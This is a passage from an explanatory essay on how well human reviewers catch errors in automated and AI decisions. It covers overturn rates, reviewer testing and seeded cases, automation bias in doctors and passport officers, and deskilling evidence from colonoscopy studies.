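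If people appeal a share *a* of decisions, and reviewers overturn a share *o* of those, the error rate among all the decisions is

*a* × *o* + (1 − *a*) × *u*,

where *u* is the error rate among decisions that nobody appealed. An overturn rate contains no information about *u*. For the Medicare Advantage refusals, *a* × *o* is 9.6%. If every refusal that went unchallenged was right, 9.6% of all refusals were wrong. If every one of them was wrong, the figure is about 98%. Even this very wide range assumes that the appeal reviewers were always right, and that no appeal succeeded only because of new evidence.

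People who have been wrongly refused are more likely to appeal, so the true figure is probably nearer the low end. Finding it requires checking a random sample, as the inspector general of the US health department did in a report published in 2022. Reviewers examined 250 refusals to approve treatment in advance, drawn at random from those issued by 15 large Medicare Advantage insurers in one week of June 2019. They found that 13% of such refusals were for requests that met Medicare's coverage rules and should have been approved. That is far below the four in five that one might infer from the appeals, though the two figures come from different years.

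If 13% of the 3.2 million refusals in 2023 were also wrong, patients would have received about 416,000 wrong refusals. Insurers overturned only about 306,000 refusals on appeal. Some of those reversals depended on new documents and didn't necessarily correct a mistake, so more than 110,000 wrong refusals would have been left in place.

Changes in the overturn rate are also easy to misread. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 refusals are wrong. Half of the people wrongly refused and 2% of those correctly refused appeal, for a total of 68 appeals. A perfect reviewer overturns 50 of them, or 74%. Then the insurer adds an appeal button to its app, and 20% of the people correctly refused use it. The same reviewer now overturns 50 of 230 appeals, or 22%, although the model is as good as before. Without the button, the rate would also fall to 22% if the reviewer became careless and overturned only 15 of the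 68 appeals.

A low overturn rate can therefore mean that the first decisions were good, that appealing is easy, or that the people who hear appeals rarely disagree with the system. Specialists could identify careless reviewers by rechecking a random sample of rejected appeals, and could estimate the error rate by rechecking a sample of unappealed decisions. Overturn rates are still useful for deciding where to look. If a platform reverses 60% of appealed removals under one rule and 10% under another, the first rule deserves attention, even though the difference may come partly from who appeals.

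### Reviewers the court did not believe in

Some people have to dispute whether a person reviewed their case at all. On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on claims by drivers in Britain and Portugal whose accounts Uber had deactivated for alleged fraud. Software had detected suspicious patterns, and Uber said that employees on a specialist team had then investigated. A lower court had accepted this in 2021.

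The appeal court concluded that the human involvement was little more than symbolic. Uber had failed to show what its employees contributed to the decisions or what qualified them to decide, and nobody had discussed the accusations with the drivers. The GDPR therefore required Uber to give the drivers information about the logic behind the decisions.

The ruling puts the burden of proof on the organisation. Uber would have been in a stronger position with a record of what an employee had looked at in each case, what they concluded and why, which amounts to an ordinary annotation with a reason attached. A conversation with the driver might have helped even more, because someone accused of faking trips can explain a cancelled fare or a strange route that the software flags as fraud.

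Similar arguments about employees will now arise in California. In September 2026, the Governor announced measures that include a ban on relying only on AI to discipline or dismiss someone. An employer whose managers approve every AI recommendation will claim that it relied on the managers as well as the AI, and the dismissed worker will want to know what those managers did.

### Michigan's fraud findings

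Michigan rechecked its fraud decisions without waiting for everyone to appeal. In October 2013 the state's unemployment agency introduced MiDAS, a system that compared claimants' records with their employers' records and looked for signs of fraud. When the records disagreed, it sent the claimant a questionnaire. If the claimant didn't answer in time, the system could automatically find them guilty of fraud. The agency then demanded the benefits back, plus a penalty of up to four times that amount.

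After lawsuits and pressure from politicians, the agency reviewed the fraud findings made up to 2015. Robert Charette gave the results in *IEEE Spectrum* in 2018:

| | Fraud findings reviewed | Share that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **MiDAS alone** | 40,195 | 85% |
| **Some human involvement** | 22,589 | 44% |

That makes about 44,000 false findings, nearly 10,000 of them in cases that a person had handled. Because the agency reviewed the findings whether or not anyone had appealed, these figures are much closer to an error rate than an overturn rate is. They cover only people the agency accused, so they don't measure how much fraud it missed.

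The two groups may have contained different kinds of case, and "some human involvement" could mean anything from a full investigation to a single phone call, so we can't conclude from the lower figure that human involvement halved the errors. The staff could also have been careful and still left 44% of the findings wrong. Suppose they started with the same mix as the system, with 85 false accusations in every 100, and never cleared anyone who was guilty. To reach 44%, they would have had to clear about 73 of the 85 innocent people, or 86%. Even a reviewer that good can't make a system like MiDAS safe to use. Staff who caught half of the false accusations would have left about 74% of the findings wrong.

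Appeals did little to stop this at the time. MiDAS often sent its questionnaires and notices to online accounts that people had stopped checking once their benefits ended. Many learned of the accusation only when the state took their tax refund or part of their wages, after the deadline to appeal had passed.

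## Training reviewers and testing whether they catch errors

People learn from practice when they soon find out whether they were right, meet enough errors to learn what errors look like, and have a correct answer to compare with their own. An ordinary review queue offers little of this, so someone who reviews thousands of cases may not become good at it.

### What a queue teaches

If a moderator reviews 200 outputs a day from a model that is wrong 2% of the time, four of those outputs are wrong. A moderator with a 60% catch rate spots two or three of them and approves the rest, which look the same as correct outputs. With a 4% false override rate, the moderator also overturns about eight correct outputs, mistaking them for errors. Without feedback, the moderator will conclude that the model is wrong about 5% of the time and that they catch every error.

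Reviewers get patchy feedback on their decisions. If a user successfully appeals against a removal, the moderator who confirmed it may never find out, and a threat that the moderator left up comes back for review only if someone reports it. Emergency dispatchers can get better feedback because the ambulance crew soon learns whether the patient was in cardiac arrest, but someone still has to tell the dispatcher. Recruiters get almost no feedback on the applicants they reject.

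### Experience without feedback

Passport officers compare faces every day for years, mostly without learning whether they were right. In *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014), 30 officers in Sydney compared people standing at their desks with photos on a laptop. The officers accepted 14% of the photos that showed someone else and rejected 6% of the valid ones. The test was easier than the real job because the photos were only days old and the researchers had to pick each impostor from a small group of students, which limited how closely the impostors could resemble the people they were matched with.

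Officers with long service did no better than recent recruits. On a standard face-matching test, the officers averaged 79.2%, about the same as the general public's 81.3%. Nearly all had taken a short course on comparing faces feature by feature. White and colleagues suggest that experience didn't help because officers rarely get feedback. That is plausible, but the study didn't vary feedback, and the researchers describe the gains from feedback-based training elsewhere as modest.

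*Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (White, Dunn and colleagues, 2015) tested a task closer to AI review. Software searched more than a million Australian passport photos and returned the eight faces most like an applicant's. Participants had 18 seconds to decide whether any of the eight was the applicant. In real passport checks, a match could expose someone applying under a second name.

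| | Number tested | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| **Untrained students and members of the public** | 48 | 47.6% |
| **Passport officers who use the software daily** | 24 | 48.1% |
| **Specialist facial examiners** | 7 | 69.1% |

The officers checked about 60 such lists a day at work, or some 13,000 a year, but did no better on the test than people who had never seen one. Half of the test lists contained a match, so anyone who answered "no match" every time would have scored 50%, slightly more than the officers did, without catching any fraud.

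The specialists picked the wrong face much less often than the others, but they were just as likely to say "no match" when the applicant was there. It isn't clear where their skill came from. They had more training, did more detailed comparisons and worked alongside other specialists, but people with a talent for faces may also have been more likely to take the job and stay in it. Years of service didn't predict accuracy among the specialists either.

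Accuracy among individual passport staff ranged from 20% to 85%, so White and colleagues recommend choosing staff by testing them on the task. An employer can do this without knowing how the best people became good at it. The test should include the model's output because, according to *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, people find it harder to overrule a wrong label on a pair of faces than to judge the pair correctly with no label.

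Organisations more often select for experience, and some also require a test. OpenAI did both for GDPval, which measures how well AI does professional work. The professionals who wrote its tasks needed at least four years in their occupation and had to pass an interview, a training course and a quiz (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025, *GDPval*).

### Letting trainees see the system fail

Warning people that a system can fail seems to do less than letting them see it fail. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) reports an experiment in which 23 engineering students ran a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, named the fault and recommended a repair. The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail and told them to check it. During training, about half also saw it miss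 two of ten faults.

In the test that followed, the aid worked correctly nine times and then gave no alarm for the tenth fault. Of the students who had only received a warning, 80% failed to notice in time, compared with 18% of those who had seen the aid miss something in training. When the aid missed another fault later, 22% of the warned students and 18% of the others failed to notice in time. The warned students seem to have learned from the first miss what the others had learned in training.

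The effect didn't extend to other kinds of failure. When the aid eventually gave a wrong diagnosis, 74% of the students followed it, and earlier experience of missed alarms made no difference. A fifth of those who followed it had looked at all the information that proved it wrong. In an earlier experiment described by Bahner and colleagues, trainees who had seen wrong diagnoses checked later ones more thoroughly, but they didn't watch the system more closely when there was no alarm. Moderators would therefore need to practise on both posts that a classifier wrongly flagged and posts it wrongly passed. The later experiment was small, and because the test came on the same day as the training, it can't show how long the benefit lasts.

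Courses for professionals usually teach about AI in general. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases after 20 hours of training, which included how to evaluate an AI's output critically. They could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For a random half of the doctors, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. Those doctors scored 73.3%, and the others scored 84.9%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points. If all of that difference came from the three altered cases, scores on those cases were about 28 points lower.

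Every doctor in the trial had taken the training, so the trial shows that trained doctors still follow wrong advice, but not whether untrained doctors would have followed it more often. *Effectiveness of Informed AI Use on Clinical Competence of General Practitioners* reports that doctors who used AI after a tailored course scored higher on test cases than before, but it also had no group that used AI without the course.

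*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial that changed the display instead. It gave 72 doctors with AI training six cases with ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which were deliberately wrong. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, based on assessments by three language models from different families. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the others. Because the rating showed them which recommendations to doubt, the result is evidence for a second check by other models. The trial did not test whether the doctors would find errors better without the traffic light.

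An older review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concluded that training and instructions can't prevent automation bias in experts or beginners. The spacecraft experiment is consistent with this, since exposure to failures reduced one type of error without eliminating it and had no effect on another.

### Why reviewers miss rare errors

In most of these experiments, the system was wrong far more often than a good model is. The results probably overstate how well people would catch a good model's errors, because people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites a simulated baggage-screening task in which cutting the share of bags with a target from 50% to 1% quadrupled the share of targets that people missed.

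People could miss more because they become worse at telling targets from other things, or because they demand more evidence before reporting one. Signal detection theory, a standard way of analysing such decisions, separates the two. If *c* is the catch rate and *f* the false override rate, a reviewer's ability to tell wrong outputs from right ones is

*d′* = *z*(*c*) − *z*(*f*),

where *z* converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so that *z*(50%) is 0 and *z*(84%) is about 1. A reviewer who catches 84% of errors and wrongly overrides 16% of correct outputs has a *d′* of about 2. So does a reviewer who catches 60% and wrongly overrides 4%. They have the same ability, but the one with fewer false overrides demands more evidence before overriding.

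*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people needed much more evidence before reporting one, but their ability to distinguish targets did not reliably change. Professionals showed no reliable advantage over novices. Smaller studies tended to report larger effects, so the true effect may be somewhat smaller than the average.

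When errors are rare, a doubtful case is more likely to be harmless, so demanding more evidence makes some sense. But it does harm where missing an error is much worse than a false override, as with a tumour or a credible threat. People also stop looking sooner when errors are rare. According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, they inspect fewer objects and are quicker to say nothing is there.

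Feedback can make this worse. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift in studies where people learned after every case whether they had been right, probably because nearly all of that feedback confirms that there was nothing to find. The studies differed in other ways too, but experiments that varied feedback directly, with road hazards and with images of blood cells, also suggest that feedback increases the shift.

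Feedback might still have helped the passport officers tell faces apart by showing them which ones they had confused, even if constant confirmation also made them slower to suspect fraud. Organisations should consider that second effect when deciding what feedback to give. A moderator who hears "correct" after each of 98 routine approvals learns mainly that errors are rare. Showing the moderator the two errors and explaining how to recognise them takes less time and probably teaches more.

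### Planting errors in the queue

Guns and explosives are rare in passengers' bags, so airport software inserts pictures of them into some X-ray images. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes this practice, called threat image projection, which many countries require. If the screener spots the inserted picture, a message immediately explains that it was a test. Screeners whose monthly score falls below a set standard have to take remedial training.

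Becker and colleagues tested whether such seeded cases also help people find real targets. In their first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls, and a T was present in 10% of ordinary trials. Adding seeded trials, which always contained a T and were followed by feedback, helped the students find more of the Ts in the ordinary trials without raising more false alarms.

The benefit depended on which targets the researchers seeded. When students searched for both T and O but every seeded trial contained the same letter, they got better at finding only that letter. In an eye-tracking version that seeded one letter four times as often as the other, the catch rate on ordinary trials rose from 68.0% to 75.6%. Students looked at about as many items as before, but they looked first at those resembling the letter seeded more often. Another experiment suggested that seeded cases work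 mainly by making targets seem more common, and that the feedback matters less.

Searching for letters, as the students did, is very different from moderating threats, but the spacecraft experiment produced a similar result with another very different task. In both experiments, people became more alert to the kind of failure they had met, but not to other kinds. A platform that seeds only nude images that its classifier missed should therefore expect little improvement in catching missed threats. It could seed recent confirmed errors of many kinds, and keep a few kinds out of training to test whether reviewers can recognise something new.

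Seeding also has drawbacks. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts to improve the detection of rare targets. Only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and they also raised false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases into breast screening did not improve detection over having two people read each scan. Where a missed error has serious consequences, a second reader may be the better choice.

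### The checks that developers invent

Reviewers work out their own methods when nobody organises training. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 experienced software developers in the summer of 2025 for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026). The developers all used software agents, which are AI systems that plan a programming task, write the code and run tools on their own.

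The developers did much of their oversight before the agent produced any output. They set limits on what it could do, worked out a plan with it, and split the work into small pieces they could test separately. They rarely watched the agent while it worked. Most talked mainly about reviewing the finished code, and how closely they reviewed it depended on its purpose. One read and approved every line of code that would join a larger system, while another let agents "run wild" on prototypes.

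To save time, developers relied on four shortcuts:

- assuming that the agent had followed its plan, and checking the plan instead of the work
- treating code as correct if it passed its tests
- skimming summaries and parts of the code for anything odd
- trusting the agent in areas they didn't know themselves

The tests come closest to meeting the conditions for learning, because they give quick and fairly objective feedback. But they only cover what somebody thought to test, and Dhanorkar and colleagues cite research on agents' code that passes its tests and still doesn't work. Trusting the agent in unfamiliar areas is the riskiest shortcut, since the reviewer is least likely to notice a mistake there. One developer had released a feature in Go, a language they hadn't known a month earlier, after reading every line and finding that the code "looked legit".

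Another developer gave the same prompt to two agents and felt more confident when the answers matched. Matching answers are useful evidence only if the agents tend to make different mistakes. Some developers had also noticed patterns, such as agents drifting off task after a long session. An organisation could check this pattern by comparing error rates in short and long sessions, and teach it to new reviewers if it is real.

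The interviews show what developers do but don't measure how many bugs they catch. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. Most of the 17 delegated fairly small tasks, and the shortcuts may work less well on longer ones.

### How to test a reviewer

A test has to show what a reviewer does with wrong outputs and with right ones. It can combine four sources of evidence:

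1. Mix seeded cases into the normal queue, including both wrong and correct model outputs. Reviewers shouldn't be able to recognise them, and the software must not act on the decisions, so that no real user loses an account because of a test.
2. Give a random sample of ordinary cases to a second reviewer, who sees neither the model output nor the first reviewer's decision. A specialist settles any disagreement.
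3. Record the time spent on each case, separately for approvals and overrides.
4. Have a specialist recheck a random sample of overrides and record the share that they uphold.

Seeded cases measure the catch rate and the false override rate directly, but only for errors that somebody already knows about. Blind second review can find the others. The time reviewers spend on each case and the number of their overrides that are upheld help explain a bad result. For example, a reviewer may be approving most outputs within three seconds.

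Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, explain why ordinary cases make a weak test. They study exams in which candidates may use AI, where someone can get a good mark by copying the AI's answer. They call the success rate of the best such effortless strategy the AI floor, and show that it multiplies the information a question gives about a person by

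1 − floor / *P*,

where *P* is that person's chance of getting the question right. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time and a reviewer decides 95% of cases correctly. Approving everything would succeed 90% of the time, so the multiplier is 1 − 0.90 / 0.95, or about 5%. An ordinary case then reveals about a twentieth as much about the reviewer as one with no floor.

Reviewers who approve or override everything will fail a test that mixes seeded errors with correct outputs. Peh and colleagues also recommend capping the overall mark for a serious failure. They cite clinical exams at one medical school, where many students with high marks had missed steps essential to patient safety. Likewise, a moderator who overlooks a credible threat shouldn't be able to make up for it by judging a hundred spam posts correctly.

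### How many cases a test needs

If a reviewer catches a share *c* of *n* errors, the usual 95% margin on the catch rate is approximately

1.96 × √(*c* × (1 − *c*) / *n*).

If a reviewer catches 60% of 50 seeded errors, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points, so their true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 74%. The last column of the table shows how many ordinary cases it would take to find the same number of natural errors if 2% of outputs are wrong.

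| Errors in the test | Margin on a catch rate of 60% | Ordinary cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 14 points | 2,500 |
| 100 | 10 points | 5,000 |
| 200 | 7 points | 10,000 |
| 400 | 5 points | 20,000 |

Testing reviewers on natural errors takes even more work than the table shows, because someone would have to work out the correct answer to all 2,500 cases to find the 50 that the model got wrong. The organisation already has the answers for seeded cases.

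A test with 50 errors is enough to identify a reviewer who catches almost nothing, but not to rank competent reviewers. If one reviewer catches 60% of 50 errors and another catches 75%, the margin of error on the difference is about 18 points, so the gap could be due to chance. The average for a team of 20 reviewers, each tested on 50 errors, has a margin of only about three points, provided they don't all judge the same 50 cases.

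Measuring the false override rate requires its own large sample of correct outputs. If a reviewer wrongly overrides 4% of correct outputs, the margin of error is nearly three percentage points with 200 correct cases and about one point with 1,500. That precision can matter because a difference of less than a point may decide whether the reviewer removes more errors than they add.

These margins are valid only if the cases are a random sample of the errors that matter. Peh and colleagues cite a long-standing finding in performance testing that people's scores depend heavily on which tasks they are given. Testing a reviewer on fifty versions of the same mistake would therefore provide little evidence of how they handle other mistakes.

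Seeding can also change the behaviour it measures. Adding 50 errors to 2,500 ordinary cases roughly doubles the error rate, from 2% to 4%, which may make reviewers more alert than usual. If the organisation seeds at the same rate all year, the test conditions at least match those of everyday work.

### Scores that mislead on their own

Because proper tests take effort, managers may prefer figures that the software already records, such as the override rate. But two reviewers with the same override rate can leave very different numbers of errors. Suppose a model gets 50 of 1,000 decisions wrong, and two reviewers each override 68. One corrects 45 errors and overrides 23 correct decisions, leaving 28 wrong. The other corrects 30 errors and overrides 38 correct decisions, leaving 58 wrong, which is more than the model got wrong on its own.

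The share of overrides that specialists uphold doesn't measure how many errors a reviewer misses. A reviewer who overrides only the five most obvious errors out of 50 can have every override upheld and still miss 90% of the errors.

Review speed is hard to interpret. Fast approvals may mean that a reviewer has stopped looking, as people tend to do when targets are rare, or that the cases are easy. Slower work isn't necessarily more accurate. In the 2014 study, passport officers took much longer than students to compare pairs of photos but were not significantly more accurate overall.

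Agreement with an auditor has the same flaw as simple accuracy. If 2% of outputs are wrong, a reviewer who approves everything agrees with a perfect auditor 98% of the time. A second reviewer, who catches 60% of the errors and wrongly overrides 3% of the correct outputs, agrees only 96.3% of the time. But if a missed error does five times as much harm as a false override, the second reviewer's decisions lead to less harm. Per 1,000 outputs, approving everything leaves 20 missed errors, or 100 units of harm, while the second reviewer leaves eight missed errors and about 29 false overrides, or 69 units.

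Real auditors aren't perfect either. In the GDPval project, experts compared pieces of work from their own occupation without being told which came from an AI. Patwardhan and colleagues report that the experts spent over an hour on each comparison and agreed with one another 71% of the time. On work like that, a reviewer who disagrees with an auditor isn't necessarily wrong.

### What targets and workload teach

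Reviewers get better at whatever their targets reward. With a target of 97% agreement, the reviewer in the last example would fail and the person who approved everything would pass. After a few months under that target, reviewers would have good reason to override less, whatever their training had taught them.

Workload limits how much careful checking reviewers can practise. If a quick look takes 45 seconds and a careful check takes three minutes, a moderator who has to close 400 cases in eight hours has time to check 80 of them carefully. Raising the quota by 25%, to 500 cases, leaves time for only about 47 careful checks, a drop of about 40%. Other duties can also reduce checking, since *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* found that people neglect to monitor a system mainly when other tasks compete for their attention.

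A moderator in this position has to choose which cases deserve the three minutes, and an organisation can teach moderators to choose well. It can show them where the model has recently failed, and use seeded cases to test whether they slow down for similar ones. Without knowing where the model fails, they will probably use shortcuts like the developers' skimming.

A target based on seeded cases, like the one for airport screeners, is a good incentive as long as it also counts false overrides. But monthly scores are noisy. If reviewers must catch at least 60% of 20 seeded errors a month, a reviewer whose true catch rate is 70% will fall short about one month in nine by chance. Combining several months' results before sending anyone for retraining would make it less common to retrain reviewers who meet the standard.

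## What skill at reviewing leaves out

Tests of reviewing skill measure what people do with a case that a model has already prepared. Someone who decides a case from the start has to prepare it first, and a reviewer can score well for years without ever doing this.

### One harassment report, handled twice

Imagine that a woman tells a social media company that her former partner is harassing her. As evidence, she links to a comment he left under one of her photos: "Nice new front door." She moved house last month and hasn't told him where she lives.

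| | Person deciding from the start | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| **What to look for** | Asks what could make this comment threatening, such as a recent move | Gets the classifier's question: is this comment abusive? |
| **Evidence** | Reads his earlier messages, looks for new accounts, asks her about the door | Sees the comment and a harassment score of 4% |
| **Options** | Remove the comment, stop him contacting her, suspend his accounts, tell her how to get help | Confirm "no violation" or override it |
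| **Reasons** | Explains how the comment fits his other behaviour | Picks a policy clause from a menu |

The comment's wording is friendly, so a reviewer could read it very carefully and still agree with the model. That wouldn't be automation bias, because the evidence against the model isn't on the screen. A reviewer who overrides the model on a hunch can take the comment down, but the man can still write to her.

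A reviewer's catch rate depends partly on what the file contains. Suppose a model gets 100 reports wrong, and the files contain enough evidence to reveal 60 of the mistakes. A reviewer who spots 80% of those 60 corrects 48. With training that raises the rate to 90%, the reviewer would correct six more. If the software also showed the account's history, and this made 85 of the mistakes visible, the same reviewer would correct 68 with no extra training. Seeded cases won't show that real files lack evidence if the people who write them always include the evidence a reviewer needs.

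Many jobs fall between the two columns. Allegheny's call workers look up a family's records themselves, and a reviewer who hears a dispute may get evidence that the model never had. Original decision-making can also turn into review without a change of job title. BMJ's *Don't let AI steal your first thought* (2026) describes AI tools that organise clinical evidence, and others in development that list possible diagnoses in order of priority. A doctor who picks from such a list still makes the diagnosis, but from options that the tool has chosen and ranked.

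Two physicians, Parsons and Rodman, argue in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* that doctors must keep some of this work however accurate AI becomes, including weighing a patient's circumstances, accepting risk and taking responsibility for the outcome (UVA Research News, *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI*, 2026). Their argument is about who should answer for a decision, and it leaves open whether that person will be able to judge it. The reviewer of the harassment report could accept full responsibility for the outcome without knowing about the move.

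### Why supervisors lose the skills they need

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains how supervising a machine can weaken the skills that supervision depends on. Automation leaves the operators of an industrial plant to check that the system is working and, if it isn't, to take over or call someone more experienced.

Taking over requires practice that watching doesn't provide. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level smoothly, with few actions, while a beginner overshoots and has to keep correcting. Physical skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent a long time watching may perform like a beginner again. And people usually take over when something has gone wrong, so they have to take unusual actions and need more skill than normal.

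Knowledge also becomes harder to retrieve when people rarely use it. Bainbridge argued that operators develop a working knowledge of a process only by acting on it and seeing what happens. Classroom lessons without practical exercises don't replace that experience, and calling a supervisor doesn't help if the supervisor hasn't practised either. Bainbridge also reported a concern that the automated plants of her time relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills.

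Operators seem to have felt the loss themselves. Bainbridge knew of one plant where operators working at night would take over control by hand unless a manager was there to stop them. She thought people need to know they could take over if they had to. Without that, the job is boring but carries a lot of responsibility, and gives them no chance to develop the abilities that the responsibility requires.

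Only some of this applies to people who review cases. A moderator has no physical process to keep stable and can usually look up a rule before deciding. The argument about knowledge is more relevant. Someone who has investigated many harassment reports knows to check for new accounts after a block, but may stop thinking of it after a few years of confirming scores. The same could happen to the specialists who receive escalated cases, if they also spend their days checking model outputs. Bainbridge didn't measure how quickly this knowledge fades.

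### Colonoscopies before and after AI

The best-known evidence of deskilling from AI comes from colonoscopies. In these bowel examinations, doctors look for and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. Patients whose doctors have higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

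*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that began using AI in late 2021 to mark possible growths on the screen. As part of a randomised trial, the AI switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the AI arrived, so that the doctors could get used to it. The 19 doctors averaged about 28 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

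| | Examinations | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| **Before AI arrived** | 795 | 28.4% |
| **Afterwards, AI off** | 648 | 22.4% |
| **Afterwards, AI on** | 734 | 25.3% |

The rate without AI fell by six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). It fell at all four centres, and the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. They suggest that doctors who are used to the AI's help become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they work without it.

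The study can't establish that cause, because the trial assigned examinations to AI by date and every doctor in it used the AI. Anything else that changed that winter could also explain the fall. Poland's bowel cancer screening programme, for example, stopped on 1 January 2022. The centres used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Doctors may have worked faster, but the researchers had no data on how long each examination took. The new patients may also have differed in ways that age and sex don't capture. For more than a third of the patients in both periods, the records don't give the reason for the examination.

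The figures for examinations with AI are another reason for doubt. In an earlier randomised trial, the same device raised detection by about 20%. If the doctors and patients had stayed the same, one would expect a detection rate of about 34% with AI. It was 25.3%, lower than the doctors' rate without AI a few months before. A loss of skill might lower the rates both with and without AI, but so would a group of patients with fewer adenomas.

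The fall also varied between doctors and centres. The five women doctors' rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%. The 14 men's rate fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change small enough to be chance. Rates fell most at centres where they had started high. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. The number of advanced adenomas, the most worrying growths, found per examination hardly changed. There is therefore no sign that doctors missed more of them, but they were too rare to rule it out.

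A stronger experiment would randomly assign doctors or whole clinics to work with or without AI for several months, then test everyone without it. So far, *Augmentation or erosion?* has found direct evidence of deskilling from medical AI only in the Polish study. Yet in a survey of US health workers reported by Scientific American, 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses were concerned about losing skills by relying too much on AI.

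Deskilling among experienced doctors is plausible but unproven, and its size is unknown. The result is also an imperfect guide to moderators or benefit reviewers, because a doctor using the AI still carries out the whole examination, while a reviewer may do much less of the original task and so may lose more skill.

### People who never learn the unaided task

The Polish doctors had decades of practice before they began using AI, but a new moderator may never have judged a post without a score next to it. OnlineMedEd's *Deskilling, Never-Skilling, Mis-Skilling* uses "never-skilling" for the failure to develop a basic skill because AI did the task first, and "mis-skilling" for adopting an AI's errors as one's own reasoning.

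The medical newsletter samirgrovermd describes how never-skilling might happen in colonoscopy. Trainees who use AI in nearly all their early examinations get few chances to search the screen unaided. They may not develop a systematic search pattern of their own, because the AI's boxes seem to provide one. They also come to rely on the AI's cues to judge when they have looked thoroughly enough. The newsletter adds that there is no definitive data yet comparing these trainees with those who learned without AI.

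Some indirect evidence comes from a Danish study described in *Could using AI erode a doctor's ability to think?*, from the Association of American Medical Colleges. In the study, AI raised the detection rate of experienced doctors by more than 12% but didn't significantly improve that of inexperienced ones. This suggests that people need some skill of their own to benefit from the AI's marks. It doesn't show that AI stopped the beginners from learning, because the study compared doctors at different stages of their careers.

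In review work, mis-skilling (learning a model's errors as if they were correct) could be harder to notice than a missing skill. A moderator who learns what hate speech looks like from a classifier's flags will tend to miss what the classifier misses. If the classifier doesn't flag insults in a regional dialect, the moderator has no reason to think of them as insults. The moderator and the classifier will then agree often, and a manager may take that as a sign that both are accurate.

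### Errors outside the queue

Even a reviewer with excellent unaided judgment can't correct a model's confident mistakes if routing sends people only the doubtful cases.

*Who Should Verify?* (Bui and Mai, 2026) studied language models, without human reviewers. It examined 48 reports that a model had written about errors in forecasts of Singapore's electricity demand. Each report quoted a figure that should have matched a result in the model's calculation notebook. The two differed in five reports, and when the researchers recalculated those five from the original measurements, both figures were wrong every time.

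The five checks showed that neither source was more accurate than the other, which would have been enough if the job had been to decide which figure to publish. But the researchers also recalculated the figures in the 43 reports where the two sources matched, and 35 of those reports were wrong too. A reviewer who received only the five mismatches and corrected them all would have had a 100% catch rate on that queue, but would have fixed only five of the 40 wrong reports, or 12.5%.

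The model in this example was unreliable, and a good one would leave far fewer errors among the matches. But a review queue would still contain no evidence about the cases outside it, so reviewers who catch every error in the queue may reasonably believe that the system is working.

### Patterns that no single case shows

Reviewers can miss a fault even when they see every case it affects. For example, a fraud score might wrongly flag 6% of honest claimants in one group and 3% in another. If the first group has 10,000 honest claimants and the second has 20,000, the score wrongly flags 600 people from each. Reviewers see equal numbers from the two groups and have no reason to suspect bias. To notice it, they would need to know how many people in each group the score did not flag, and those people aren't in the queue.

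Good reviewing doesn't remove the difference between the groups either. If reviewers clear 60% of the wrongly flagged people in both groups, 2.4% of honest claimants in the first group and 1.2% in the second are still falsely accused. Reviewing reduces the number of false accusations, but honest claimants in the first group remain twice as likely to face one.

The fall in adenoma detection is another pattern of this kind. In both periods, doctors found no adenoma in most patients, so an examination that found nothing was ordinary. Neither the doctor nor an observer could have identified a fall of six percentage points from one patient. It appeared only when the researchers combined hundreds of examinations.

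### Outcomes that reach someone else

Reviewers seldom learn what happened after a decision. A doctor who misses an adenoma sees a normal result that day. If the growth becomes cancer years later, the patient may go to another hospital, and the first doctor may never hear about it.

An outcome can suggest that a rule may need changing even when the reviewer applied it correctly. Suppose the reviewer in the harassment case confirms "no violation", and specialists who later recheck the decision agree, so it was right by the company's own standard. Three months later, a court orders the man to stay away from the woman. If the company learned of this, it could ask whether its rule should take account of a recent move. Otherwise, it would keep testing reviewers on the existing rule and rewarding them for applying it correctly.

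People who make the original decision can lack this information too, and judges and recruiters often do. But someone who handles a case from the start is more likely to stay in contact with the person concerned. The woman can write back to an investigator who has asked her about the door, while a reviewer who spends 45 seconds on a comment may not know her name.

### Reviewing as a skill of its own

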